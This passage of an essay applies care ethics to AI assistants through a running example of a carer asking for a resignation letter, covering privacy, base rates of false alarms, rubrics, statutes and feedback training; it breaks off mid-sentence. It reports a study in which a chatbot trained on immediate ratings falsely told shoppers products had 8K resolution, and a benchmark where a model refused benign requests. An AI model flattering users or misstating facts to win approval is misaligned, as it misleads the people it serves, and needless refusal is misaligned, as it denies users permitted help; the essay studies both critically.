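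The assistant should therefore write the letter first, then ask one question he is free to ignore. It could recall that he mentioned his mother's nights on Monday and offer to draft a leave request as well, if the trouble is sleep more than the job. The overlap Kempermann and colleagues found gives some hope that such a question would get a useful answer, although they tested only single messages and did not let the models ask questions.

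Privacy limits what the assistant may do with an answer, and with what it already knows. It shouldn't give his mother's dementia as the reason for resigning unless he asks it to. He told the assistant about her but didn't tell his manager, and the diagnosis is hers. The assistant shouldn't search his calendar or email for signs of strain just because the app can access them. Nor should it label him a carer at risk of burnout in a file that the company can keep or sell. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella want safety checks to take account of a user's profile, but they acknowledge that this means reading and retaining more personal information. They suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire, or remain under the user's control.

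In many of these cases, the assistant should use an earlier remark only if it would be willing to tell the user where the remark came from. Suppose Derek would be alarmed to hear "on Monday you told me" because he didn't know that the app kept his conversations. Then the company should have told him, and the assistant should not use the remark.

Stricter privacy sometimes limits what the assistant notices. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, describe a new California statute on children's use of companion chatbots. From July 2027, companies that let children use these chatbots must turn off persistent conversational memory for them by default. This protects what a fifteen-year-old confides, but it also prevents a chatbot from noticing that she has asked the same worrying question three nights running. A specification can't remove that conflict, but it can require the assistant to make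 good use of whatever memory the user has agreed to.

### How often a concern is warranted

Suppose an assistant notices 80% of real needs, raises a false alarm in 15% of the chats that contain none, and 5% of all chats contain a need. These figures are invented, but they would look respectable in a test report. In 1,000 chats, 50 contain a need and the assistant notices 40 of them. It also raises a concern in about 142 of the other 950. The share of its interventions that are warranted is

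(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.1825 ≈ 22%.

Nearly four in five of the assistant's concerns in the example are mistaken because chats without a need are much more common than chats with one. OpenAI makes the same point about rare medical conditions in a footnote to its 2025 article. The article estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. If the need in the example were that rare, less than 1% of the assistant's concerns would be correct.

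Noticing more real needs would barely increase the share of the assistant's interventions that are warranted. If it caught every real need and kept the same false-alarm rate, that share would rise only to 26%. If it cut its false-alarm rate from 15% to 5% and still missed a fifth of real needs, the share would be 46%. Developers who train a model only on needs it missed could easily make matters worse, since a model that learns to speak up more often will usually also do so in chats where there is no need.

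Knowing something about the user helps more. Among people who have said they look after someone with dementia, perhaps 30% of chats contain an unmet need. If the assistant's error rates stay the same in that group, 70% of its concerns there are warranted. Derek's remark on Monday therefore matters much more than the hour he writes.

The arithmetic also gives a rough rule for how gentle to be. At 22%, any given concern is about 3.6 times as likely to be mistaken as warranted, so raising one is worthwhile only if the good it does when warranted is more than 3.6 times the harm it does when mistaken. Adding one sentence after the letter easily meets this standard, because it takes a contented user a few seconds to read and might save Derek's job. Withholding the letter until he has talked about how he is coping does not, because most people treated this way would have a new job to go to and would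 have to argue with the assistant to get their letter.

For suicide, at 0.15%, the odds against are about 125 to 1. A short line with a crisis number may still be justified, given what is at stake, but calling the police would require far stronger evidence.

The wording should allow for error too. The assistant should raise the concern as a possibility, link it to something the user said, and not repeat it if the user ignores it. Otherwise, someone with no unmet needs who chats ten times a week would get three needless messages of concern every two weeks and would soon stop reading them.

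All of this depends on graders being able to tell which chats contain a need. OpenAI's clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply in a sensitive conversation was desirable, so measured error rates for subtler needs will be rough at best.

### Deciding what to take on

Noticing that Derek may need sleep doesn't make his sleep the assistant's responsibility. For that, a specification can borrow what Collins calls the dependency principle. When an important interest is unfulfilled, and you are capable of fulfilling it at a cost that isn't too high, you have a responsibility to fulfil it. The clauses for the second phase could then read:

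- Take on a need if it is important and unmet, the assistant can meet it or a definite part of it, and the cost is acceptable, counting costs to the user and to other people.
- Keep the need in view until the help is done, the user declines it or someone else has taken it on.
- Say which part the assistant can't do, and who could do it.
- Never imply that help is on its way when nobody has arranged it.

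Derek's need for sleep is clearly important. It is less clear whether that need is unmet, because a social worker may already be arranging night care, which is another reason for the assistant to ask. The assistant is able to draft a request for leave, list questions for the doctor and explain what respite care is, but it can't sit with his mother. It can therefore take on the paperwork, and it has to say that a person is needed to cover the nights.

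The condition about cost needs some revision before it fits an assistant. A nurse with twenty minutes left in her shift can't take on everything she notices, but an assistant can write a few more paragraphs with almost no effort. If only costs to the carer counted, the principle would make the assistant responsible for almost every need it was able to meet, and it would have to give Derek a care plan along with his letter. It should be restrained mainly by the costs to Derek, which include his attention, his privacy, and the risk that he comes to rely on an app for things he could arrange himself or get from people nearby. Collins also quotes a principle from Daniel Engster that supports this restraint: we should care for others, whenever possible, "by enabling them to care for themselves".

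Other people's interests also count. Derek's mother isn't the user, but she depends on his wages and needs him to be awake. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that few health conversations with ChatGPT are about someone in the user's care, but women had such conversations much more often than men in three of the four countries. In Nigeria, they made up 11% of women's health conversations and 1% of men's. One parent in the data received advice against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease.

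### Who answers for what

An assistant that takes responsibility in this sense keeps an item open until someone has dealt with it. It can't answer for the outcome as a person could, because nobody can sue or discipline it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in systems that learn, whose behaviour is so hard to predict that it is difficult to hold a designer or operator fully responsible for a particular result. *Irresponsible Counselors* (Bertina and Shakeri, 2026) applies his idea to people who turn to chatbots for advice. In their account, users feel that they have an adviser, while responsibility is spread among designers, service providers, regulators and the users themselves. The paper is a conceptual essay by two employees of an AI company and gives no evidence about how such cases turn out.

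The responsibility gap mostly concerns blame after something has gone wrong. Even if blame remains disputed, a specification can settle in advance who will see to a need now, which is the subject of Tronto's second phase. It can assign each duty to whoever controls the thing the duty concerns.

| Party | What it controls | Duties in Derek's case |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The reply | Write the letter, mention the nights once, offer to draft a leave request, and say what it can't arrange |
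| Company that runs the app | Memory, notices, contact details and stored data | Tell users that it keeps conversations and let them delete them; keep details of local carers' services and crisis lines current; never show employers what users write |
| Developer | Training, testing and default behaviour | Train and test the model on cases like this one, publish its error rates, and warn companies about what it misses |

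Memory is an example of why the division matters. Bertina and Shakeri explain that a language model by itself remembers nothing from one conversation to the next, and that any continuity comes from the system around it. If the company had switched memory off, a model that wrote Derek's third letter without comment would not have neglected him. A company also shouldn't be able to excuse itself by saying that its assistant had taken responsibility, because the model's duties are additional to the company's.

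An assistant has to refer some needs to a person. If Derek writes that his mother has got out and he can't find her, the assistant should stop working on the letter and tell him to ring the emergency services. If he writes that he can't go on, it should ask whether he is safe and give him a crisis line. If his mother needs an assessment for night care, a doctor or the local authority has to carry it out, and that can wait until morning. The nurse in the surgical ward could hand her patient over to a colleague, but an assistant can usually only tell Derek whom to call, and it should tell him so.

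OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that goes further. An adult user can name another adult in advance, who has a week to accept the role. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case before any alert is sent. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI aims to finish this review in under an hour. Even a review that quick is slow for someone in immediate danger, so the feature can't replace a crisis number. But the user consents in advance and is warned before any alert, and a person checks the automated judgement, which matters a great deal when most alarms are false.

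### Duties already in law

Legislators have begun to write duties of this kind without reference to what a chatbot feels. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by its ability to give adaptive, human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Operators, meaning those who make the platform available to users in the state, must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. They must also tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would be misled. From July 2027 they must report each year how many referrals they made, without including personal information. A user injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.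 An inspector could check compliance with these duties without deciding whether the chatbot cares.

A similar New York statute, the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), makes it unlawful to operate or provide an AI companion without a protocol for reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The law firm Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* notes that the law covers businesses that provide a companion to users, as well as its developer.

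Adam's Law, which California's governor signed in September 2026, will replace the earlier statute's provisions on minors. If there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, operators that allow child users will have to notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The law will also require risk assessments before release and independent audits, among other things (CalMatters, 2026). More laws may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year.

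Derek's app might fall outside these laws, because California exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. But Eichen and Leong think the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, since it depends on what a system can do and not on how a company markets it. A writing assistant that remembers Derek's week and will talk with him about his mother may be closer to meeting that definition than its owners suppose.

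The statutes are useful drafting models because they specify who must act, what triggers the duty and what the act is. But they cover very little of what a care specification needs to. Derek hasn't mentioned suicide, so the duty to refer him wouldn't arise. A count of referrals also doesn't show how many were warranted or how many people the chatbot missed, and a company could raise the count by sending a helpline number to everyone who sounds tired.

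### Whether this is paternalism

Derek could reasonably object that he is an adult who asked for a letter. An assistant that looks for a need he didn't mention seems to treat him as someone who doesn't know what he wants.

Tronto largely agrees with him. One of her warning signs of bad institutional care is that the institution takes needs as given. An organisation that presumes needs are fixed, she writes, "is likely to be mistaken and to inflict harm" when it tries to meet them. She expects people to be able to determine their own needs at one level. At another level professional knowledge may be necessary, but professionals can disagree with the people they look after and may have their own agendas. The company behind an app may also have an agenda, such as keeping Derek chatting or avoiding a lawsuit.

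An assistant would be taking the carer's needs as given if it assumed either that any carer who resigns must be burnt out or that a resignation letter was all he needed. The second assumption looks more respectful, but he may be resigning because nobody has told him he could ask for leave. Tronto also notes that the needs less advantaged people express can be manipulated or distorted, so granting a request doesn't always respect the person who made it.

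It helps to ask whether the assistant adds to the user's options or takes one away. Tests can easily miss this difference. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,507 requests that are harmless from most people but risky from someone with a particular medical condition or criminal record. In one example, a person with depression wants to buy the ingredients for a margarita. The researchers counted a reply as safe only if the model refused. On average, the 18 models tested, all now old, refused 18.6% of the risky requests, which the researchers treat as a serious failure. The highest-scoring model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%, but it also refused about 30% of the requests in a comparison set where the user was described as, for instance, a healthy adult with no criminal record.

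By that measure, a model that helped with the margarita and asked how the week had been would score no better than one that noticed nothing. Training for a high score would produce an assistant that denies ordinary pleasures to people with a diagnosis. Refusal is appropriate when the thing requested is itself the danger, as in the same researchers' example of a depressed user who asks how much of a sleeping drug would be dangerous. Derek's letter is different, because he still has to decide whether to send it.

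Even a gentle question from an app at two in the morning is a form of pressure, and users should be able to turn such remarks off. The assistant also has to accept the answer. Suppose Derek replies that he has thought about leave and doesn't want it, because he would like to be at home while his mother still knows who he is. His choice is rooted in what he cares about, and Jaworska wants to protect such choices from well-meaning doctors. The assistant should say no more about leave and continue with the letter. If he comes back on Friday night for a fourth draft, it should write that one too, and raise the subject again only if something has changed.

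## Specifying competent help and response to the person helped

Derek asked for a resignation letter that takes effect immediately, and the assistant has decided to write it and mention his mother's nights once. Suppose its reply is warm and fluent but makes two mistakes. The letter thanks his manager for their years together and makes that Thursday his last day, although his contract requires a month's notice. Below the letter, the assistant tells him, incorrectly, that he has a right to six months' paid leave, and offers to draft the request. It has noticed a need and taken responsibility for meeting it, but a template from the internet would have helped him more.

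### Competence as a moral quality

In *Moral Boundaries*, Tronto judges well-meant but incompetent care more strictly than many people would. Someone who intends to care and accepts responsibility for it, but does it badly, leaves the need unmet. Unless a lack of resources is to blame, she doesn't see how anyone could show that they care without doing the work competently. She acknowledges that this aligns her with consequentialism, the family of moral theories that judge conduct by its results.

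Tronto's test case is a teacher in an underfunded school who has to teach mathematics although he doesn't know any. He does his best, so condemning him seems unfair, but Tronto replies that if trying excuses him, the officials who gave him the class can say they have "taken care of" mathematics while the pupils learn none. She thinks this happens often in large bureaucracies. Making competence a moral matter denies credit to people who arrange for care but never check that it takes place.

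The worry about unfairness matters less for an assistant, because a grader who gives a bad letter a low score isn't condemning anyone. The example of the officials is more relevant. A company that puts a cheap model in a writing app, and lets it answer questions about employment law, can't claim that merely providing a chatbot gives its users an adviser. Tronto also argues that professionals can't excuse incompetence by saying that they followed a code of ethics. A disclaimer that the assistant isn't a lawyer would be a similar excuse, because it wouldn't correct the wrong date in Derek's letter.

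Clauses for competence, the quality that goes with the third phase, might read like this:

- Do the task as well as a person who is good at that kind of work would do it.
- Check any fact that the user is likely to act on, and say which facts the assistant couldn't check.
- If the thing the user asked for has a defect that could hurt them, point it out once, even if they didn't ask.
- Stop when the need is met. Extra material counts against a reply unless the user would miss it.

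### Scoring the letter

"As well as a person who is good at that kind of work" is still too vague for two graders to agree on. Experts can make it more precise by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for one conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes medical rubrics in which each entry has a criterion, a positive or negative number of points, and a note of whether the reply met the criterion. An employment adviser and someone who has looked after a parent might agree on the following entries for Derek's letter.

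| Criterion | Points if the reply meets it |
|---|---|
| Gives him a polite letter that clearly says he is resigning | +6 |
| Warns him that his contract may require notice | +5 |
| Keeps his mother's illness out of the letter | +3 |
| Offers once, after the letter, to draft a leave request | +2 |
| Tells him he has a legal right that he doesn't have | −8 |
| Makes him answer questions before he gets the letter | −6 |
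| Adds general advice about stress or caring | −2 |

A perfect reply earns 16 points. The warm reply gets 6 for the letter, 3 for discretion and 2 for the offer, but loses 8 for claiming a right to leave that doesn't exist, for a total of 3 points, or 19%. A brisk reply with a decent letter, a warning about notice and no mention of his nights gets 14 points, or 88%. The rubric gives no credit for sounding kind, and a grader can apply it without any opinion about what the assistant feels.

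The points are invented, and the scores depend heavily on them. If the experts had taken off only 2 points for the false legal claim, the warm reply would have scored 56%, the same as a bare letter with no warning about notice. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing medical benchmark, criticizes HealthBench because people set its weights without a transparent reason for ranking one element above another. Adding up points also lets several small virtues make up for a serious error. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a benchmark for Chinese medical models, partly avoids this by giving no credit to a reply that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria for each case. For Derek's letter, it would make more sense to fail any reply that invents a legal right, however many other criteria it meets.

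### What medical rubrics have measured

HealthBench uses rubrics on a large scale. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a reply meets, and the designers checked its decisions against physicians' own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the benchmark is approaching a noise ceiling for the leading models, so the remaining differences in score may reflect little difference in quality. GPT-5 scored 57.7 out of 100, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 58.3.

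OpenAI now prefers HealthBench Professional, which tests help for clinicians. *MDIA* (2026) reports that its 525 tasks come from a pool of 15,079 conversations between physicians and chatbots, across 50 countries and 26 specialties. Scores have risen quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* lists 46.2 for GPT-5 and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra reached 64.7.

These figures include a correction for length, because a long reply has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the correction, so its final score was

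68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000) / 500 ≈ 64.7

Correcting for length can change a score by more than the difference between two models. GPT-5.1 was only 2 points behind GPT-5.2 before the correction and more than 6 points behind after it, because GPT-5.1 wrote nearly 1,500 characters more per reply. A care specification needs a similar correction. Otherwise the easiest way to score well on Derek's case is to send him, at two in the morning, everything an employment adviser, a doctor and a carers' charity might think of.

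Models also compare well with doctors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 outperformed physicians who had unlimited time and internet access. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a separate comparison involving GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users. Physicians wrote answers to representative health conversations, again without a time limit, and a different panel of physicians compared them with models' answers, reviewing 3,500 in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians and found that it less often missed a warning sign or failed to ask for needed context.

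So we can assess competence, at least in a written answer, without first knowing whether models feel. But *MDIA* warns that benchmark results can't replace studies of what happens to patients. A rubric scores only the reply. Tronto's last phase covers what happens afterward, such as whether the patient took the tablets or what Derek's manager did with the letter.

### Finding out whether the help worked

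Bennett (2023), in *Degrees of Care*, reads Tronto's account of care-receiving as a way of answering three questions. Has the care met the person's needs, how well has it met them, and do they have other needs now? An assistant can't answer all of these at the same time. As soon as Derek has read the letter, he can say whether it sounds like him. He won't know for weeks whether leaving his job has got him any sleep. The clauses for responsiveness therefore have to say when to ask as well as what to ask:

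- Straight after the help, check only what the user can already judge, such as tone or a missing detail.
- If the help leads to a step outside the conversation, ask once how it went when the user next comes back. Don't send a message to find out unless they have agreed to one.
- Ask about the user's situation and not about the assistant's performance.
- Let the answer change what the assistant does next. If it shows that the assistant made a mistake, say so and help to repair it.
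- Don't count thanks or silence as proof that the help worked.

Suppose Derek returns the following Tuesday with a question about a spreadsheet. The assistant should help with the spreadsheet, then ask in one line whether he sent the letter. He might say that he showed it to his manager, who offered him four weeks off. The letter has then served its purpose without his resigning, and he may want help agreeing a return date. Or he might say that he sent it and the manager is holding him to a month's notice. In that case the assistant should admit that it ought to have warned him about this when it drafted the letter, and help him answer the manager.

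If he says "all fine, thanks", the assistant shouldn't ask further. He may be telling the truth, or he may not want to discuss it with an app. Because his answer doesn't show which, a grader shouldn't record it as a success.

This phase matters even when the help is excellent, because the danger of paternalism that Tronto warns of grows with the carer's competence. There is good reason to trust a model that outscores physicians about the dose, but no special reason to trust it about whether Derek wants to be at home with his mother. If developers reward expert knowledge and never score how the assistant responds to the person's answer, they may get a model that treats disagreement as something to correct.

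### When the user says "just the letter"

Suppose the assistant's first reply to Derek includes an offer of a leave request, and he answers, "just the letter". An anxious assistant might take this as a sign of strain and reply with more concern. Tronto describes the same habit in institutions where experts arrange the care and other people carry it out. There, she writes, suggestions from the person receiving care are "likely to be taken to be resistance or obstruction".

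Tronto wants carers to understand someone's needs by considering his position "as that other expresses it", rather than simply putting themselves in that position and assuming that he is just like them. A developer who imagines being awake with a confused parent at two in the morning might badly want somebody to ask how things are going, but Derek has said that he wants a letter.

The next reply should therefore contain the letter and nothing about leave, his nights or how the assistant is always there for him. Any apology should be short, since he would have to read it. After that, the assistant should still not bring up leave unless something changes.

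The notice period is more difficult, because it concerns the letter itself. If the assistant has already warned him about it, it has done its duty and should use whatever date he chooses. If it hasn't, it should add a one-line warning below the letter, even though he said "just the letter". He could lose money or a reference if the letter puts him in breach of his contract, and he had no reason to think he was waiving that warning. A reasonable person would take "just the letter" as a request to stop helping with other things, not as permission to do the letter badly.

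Existing tests cover only part of this. *MDIA* notes that in 115 of the 525 tasks in HealthBench Professional, the user writes a second message that refines the question. These tasks reward a model for taking a correction into account, but the user's messages are written in advance, so they can't react to what the model does. OpenAI also has tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in which a simulated user responds to each reply, so a conversation can go wrong gradually. The score is the share of the assistant's messages that comply with OpenAI's safety policies. In conversations that OpenAI made deliberately difficult, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% on mental health, 95% on emotional reliance and 86% on self-harm, and GPT-6 Astra improved on all three.

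A test of this second kind could fairly easily include a simulated Derek. He would say "just the letter," and the grader would check whether the offer of leave reappeared in the next three drafts. A measure of policy compliance would not detect a repeated offer, since an assistant can nag someone without breaking a safety rule.

### What immediate approval teaches a model

A rating at the end of a conversation is the easiest feedback to collect, but, like a patient-satisfaction survey, it can be high even when the care was inadequate. Tronto traces the problem to the market assumption that consumers are rational, independent and informed enough to choose well. She doubts that this describes people in need of care. Derek can tell whether the letter is polite but not whether it breaks his contract, and if he believes in the six months' paid leave, he will probably give the warm reply top marks.

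Ratings do more harm when developers use them as the scores in reinforcement learning. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that a rating given at the end of a conversation is partly a prediction. The user is guessing how things will turn out, and much of that guess is based on what the assistant has just said. The assistant can therefore earn a better rating by helping or by raising the user's hopes, and raising hopes is often easier.

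They tested this with a chatbot that advised shoppers. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and a choice of three products. Only the chatbot could see a table of the products' features. Shoppers who bought nothing scored 0 for benefit, and those who bought a product that didn't meet their requirement scored −1. Those who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price they paid, so a shopper who spent £1,000 when the cheapest suitable product was £500 scored 0.5.

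Liang and colleagues trained a chatbot on ratings from simulated shoppers, played by a larger model. When the shoppers gave ratings straight after the conversation, their satisfaction rose steadily during training while their real benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot said that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. The researchers then trained another chatbot on what they call hindsight, in which the shopper gave a rating only after making a decision and the larger model had simulated the result. Satisfaction and benefit now rose together, and this chatbot said that none of the televisions was 8K. Chatbots that recommended restaurants or advised students on courses showed a similar pattern.

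The researchers also recruited 200 people to try the shopping chatbots. Half used one trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on hindsight. Participants rated the conversation, found out whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and rated it again.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
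| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received similar immediate ratings, so a company that looked only at those ratings might have picked the one that left most of its customers with regrets. For that chatbot, the immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with how much people benefited.

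The chatbot had learned sycophancy, at least about shopping, but the evidence that this spreads to other subjects is weaker. On a separate sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate ratings raised this slightly to 0.700, and training on hindsight lowered it slightly to 0.667. The models were small and are now old, and another model supplied the training feedback. But the incentive Liang and colleagues identify doesn't depend on the size of the model, and a more capable model would presumably be better at raising hopes.

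### Using hindsight for Derek

A developer could apply the same method to the letter. After the assistant replies, a simulated Derek decides whether to send it, and a second model predicts what happens over the next month, given his contract and his manager. The simulated Derek then rates the help. The second model must not see the assistant's reassurances. Liang and colleagues withhold the conversation from the model that predicts results, so that an assistant gains nothing by describing those results too optimistically. They argue that this is also why the method works even when the predictions are somewhat inaccurate.

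Derek's case is harder to judge than the purchase of a television. A table can show whether a screen has 8K resolution, and his contract states how much notice he owes, but no comparable source can establish whether he is better off at home with his mother. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that situations with many stages may need simulations that adapt as events unfold. Even those would reflect somebody's idea of a good life for Derek, so a developer should rely on simulated hindsight mainly for results that someone could check.

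Hindsight is also limited mostly to the path a person took. In the experiment with human shoppers, those who bought nothing received no further information. If the assistant talked Derek out of resigning, he would never find out what resigning was like, and he might have little to regret. A developer who trained only on regret could end up with an assistant that discourages people from doing much.

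### Ratings, follow-up and outside judges

Simulation is attractive partly because real follow-up is slow and incomplete. Suppose 1,000 people get help with a letter like Derek's, which leaves 700 better off and 300 worse off. If 20% of the first group and 5% of the second answer a question about it a month later, the company hears from 140 satisfied people and 15 unhappy ones. It would conclude that the help worked for about 90% of people, when the true figure is 70%. These numbers are invented, and people with complaints might instead be more likely to answer. The company can't tell which group answered more often unless it tries to reach some of the people who didn't answer. Follow-up is still the only one of these methods that can show what happened to Derek himself.

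Outside judges don't have to wait, and they can spot errors that the user can't. The physicians who compared doctors' answers with GPT-5.5 Instant's were such judges, but they knew nothing about the people asking beyond what was in the conversation. Tronto would probably also object that a comparison shows only which answer is better. She makes this criticism of competition between care providers, since it sets no standard for care and even the best provider may be bad. Rubrics are an improvement because each criterion sets a standard that all the replies could fail to meet.

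But experts tend to decide what goes into a rubric. OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed over 700,000 replies, and turns their feedback into criteria. The company describes no similar role for patients. Tronto considers it a warning sign of bad institutional care when people can't judge the care they receive because others think they lack the expertise. This is a good reason to let people who have cared for a parent write some of the criteria and set some of the points in Derek's rubric, since they might well take off more than 2 points for advice about stress.

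Developers could treat immediate ratings as reasonable evidence about tone and whether the user got what they asked for, but give them no weight on questions of fact. Experts should decide whether the notice period is right. Derek should have the last word on how the help affected his life. If he says a month later that it made things worse, despite a high rubric score, the rubric may be missing a criterion.

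His sister, like the daughter at a hospital bedside, might notice things that neither he nor an expert can see, but the assistant shouldn't contact her without his permission. His mother is also affected and can't give a rating. Tronto allows for this in a 2013 passage that Bennett quotes. She writes that the person who received the care may respond but sometimes can't, and that others nearby may be able to assess it instead.

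### Whether help has to be received as care

Some care ethicists give the recipient a stronger role than this. On their view, which Bennett calls the recognition claim, one person has cared for another if and only if the other recognises the first person's actions as caring. Derek could then stop good help from counting as care just by not seeing it as caring.

Noddings holds that two people are in a caring relation only if one cares for the other and the other recognises it. She also gives practical reasons for requiring a response. Parents become exhausted when their babies can't respond normally, as do teachers whose pupils never react, because they get nothing back. A response also shows carers whether their efforts are working. Besides gratitude, she counts renewed energy for a project or "a general glow of well-being" as a response.

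The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay reaches a similar conclusion from Gilbert Ryle's distinction between words for tasks, such as "treat" and "search", and words for achievements, such as "cure" and "find". A doctor can treat a patient without curing him. Kittay thinks that care, in its full moral sense, is an achievement, so someone who unknowingly waters a plant with vinegar and kills it hasn't cared for it, despite meaning well. When the recipient is a person, Kittay adds, the actions "are not yet care" until that person takes them up as care.

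Bennett accepts that the response matters but denies that it determines whether care took place. A patient in a coma can catch pneumonia and recover with treatment without being aware of either, so Kittay's comparison with medicine doesn't show that the person who benefits must recognise the achievement. The vinegar example shows that care needs some good result, but it can't show that this result must be recognition, because a plant can't recognise anything. Bennett also thinks that Noddings and Kittay confuse care with good care. In everyday life people receive better and worse care, and a theory that allows only care or no care leaves no term for the worse kind.

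Kittay could answer that the patient in the coma was cured but not cared for, and the example alone wouldn't prove her wrong. The argument about degrees is more persuasive, particularly for someone who has to write a specification. If care is all or nothing, the warm reply with the false legal claim and the letter without a warning about notice each either count as care or don't, which doesn't help a developer much in improving a model. Bennett suggests a scale from care through good care to optimal care, the best that anyone could have done in the circumstances.

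Kittay reads Tronto as an ally because care-receiving is one of Tronto's four phases of care. Bennett thinks this is a mistake, and Tronto's text supports him. Tronto uses the person's response to judge and improve the care, and she measures good care by how well the four phases fit together. If the person doesn't see the care as care, something may have gone wrong that the carer should look into, but care may still have occurred.

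Developers have a further reason to reject the recognition claim as a target. A model rewarded whenever users recognised its replies as caring would learn to produce whatever gets that recognition, which may be sympathetic phrases and agreement. This amounts to training on immediate approval. Noddings observes that people sometimes respond as though they felt cared for when they don't, which she calls "ethical heroism". A carer may need this kindness, but a developer who trains on such responses will wrongly conclude that the users felt cared for.

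### If Derek says it isn't care

Suppose Derek sends the letter, gets his month at home, and writes, "You're a program. Don't pretend this is care." He accepts the help but denies that it is care. By Noddings's and Kittay's standards he is right. Kittay does allow that a human being whose care goes unrecognised may still deserve praise for altruism, though not as a carer. On Bennett's view, neither Derek's denial nor the quality of the letter settles whether the assistant cared, because it remains open whether a system without feelings can care at all.

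The specification doesn't need to settle it either. The letter was polite, the warning about notice was correct and the assistant asked only once about his nights, so graders should give it the same points whatever he calls it. They should deduct points if it argues with him, sounds hurt or tries to convince him that it cares.

They should also check whether the assistant learns anything from what he said. He may just be making a point about machines. But if its drafts came with lines about how hard this must be for him, he may be asking it to leave them out, and it should write more plainly from then on. If he doesn't want its help at all, it should stop offering.

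Kittay notes that a person can benefit from experiencing someone else's desire to care for them, even when the effort fails. Derek may still not get this benefit from an app, since people can react differently to the same words once they know an AI wrote them. If he wants somebody to care that he has been awake all week, the assistant can help him write to his sister.

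## Turning the phases into a written target, training signals and tests

Derek's assistant now has seventeen clauses to follow, four for each of the first three phases and five for responsiveness. A developer can't train or test a model on them yet, partly because some of them conflict. The assistant has to keep track of a need until someone has dealt with it, but it also has to drop the subject once Derek turns down an offer. The clauses also provide no way to compare a reply in which the assistant notices a great deal but listens badly with one in which it does everything fairly well. Two earlier projects have adapted Tronto's phases for designers to use, one for robots and one for AI in public life.

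### Van Wynsberghe's method for robots

The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe developed Care Centered Value Sensitive Design for robots that help nurses, and in 2016 proposed using it for robots in homes, shops and offices too. It builds on value sensitive design, an older approach in which designers consider ethical and social values throughout their work. Critics had complained that the older approach gave no grounds for choosing which values to include. Van Wynsberghe used Tronto's four qualities, though she calls the fourth reciprocity. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* (2024) describes the result as arguably the most developed attempt to apply care ethics to assistive robots.

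*From Moral Will to Moral Skill* (Landuyt, 2026) sets out the method's six steps. Designers describe how people give care before the robot arrives, and identify the values, roles and responsibilities in that care. They describe the robot, then analyse the care again with the robot in place. Finally, they compare the two situations and recommend changes to the design or to policy.

In Derek's case, they would start with what he would have done without the app. Perhaps he would have asked his sister to read the letter, and she would have asked who was sitting up with their mother. If the app writes a perfect letter at two in the morning and nobody in the family hears that he is resigning, the reply could earn full marks while the care around him gets worse. Van Wynsberghe distinguishes robots that preserve or strengthen the relationship between a carer and the person cared for from robots that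 weaken or end it. A grader can't see this difference in a single reply, so a developer would have to study users over time.

Van Wynsberghe also limits the method to activities that respond to a need, meaning something a person can't survive or be well without, and whoever has the need must take part intentionally. People need water but only want beer, so a bartending robot doesn't qualify. A milking robot does, because the cow walks up to it for relief. Van Wynsberghe calls the milking robot a care giver, although it presumably feels nothing for the cow. She also writes that a care practice involves compassion and empathy, so she may expect the people around a robot to supply them. She says her approach concerns the ethics of designers, users and regulators, not of the robots. A care specification instead uses the same four qualities to judge what the assistant does.

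The method remained mostly theoretical for years, and in 2024 *From care practices to speculative vignettes* reported no known empirical study that had followed it. Landuyt then tried it at a robotics company, on a robot porter that has to get through crowded corridors. Interviews with 19 engineers and caregivers showed that the two groups used the same words for different things. Engineers took responsiveness to mean simply whether the robot reacted, while caregivers meant something social. The engineers wanted to help patients, but the method had no step for the long period of coding between describing the robot and evaluating it, and one engineer admitted that he hadn't thought about the values much during that period.

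As a result, numbers in the software settled ethical questions without anyone discussing them. Twenty times a second, the robot generated 250 possible paths and gave each a cost:

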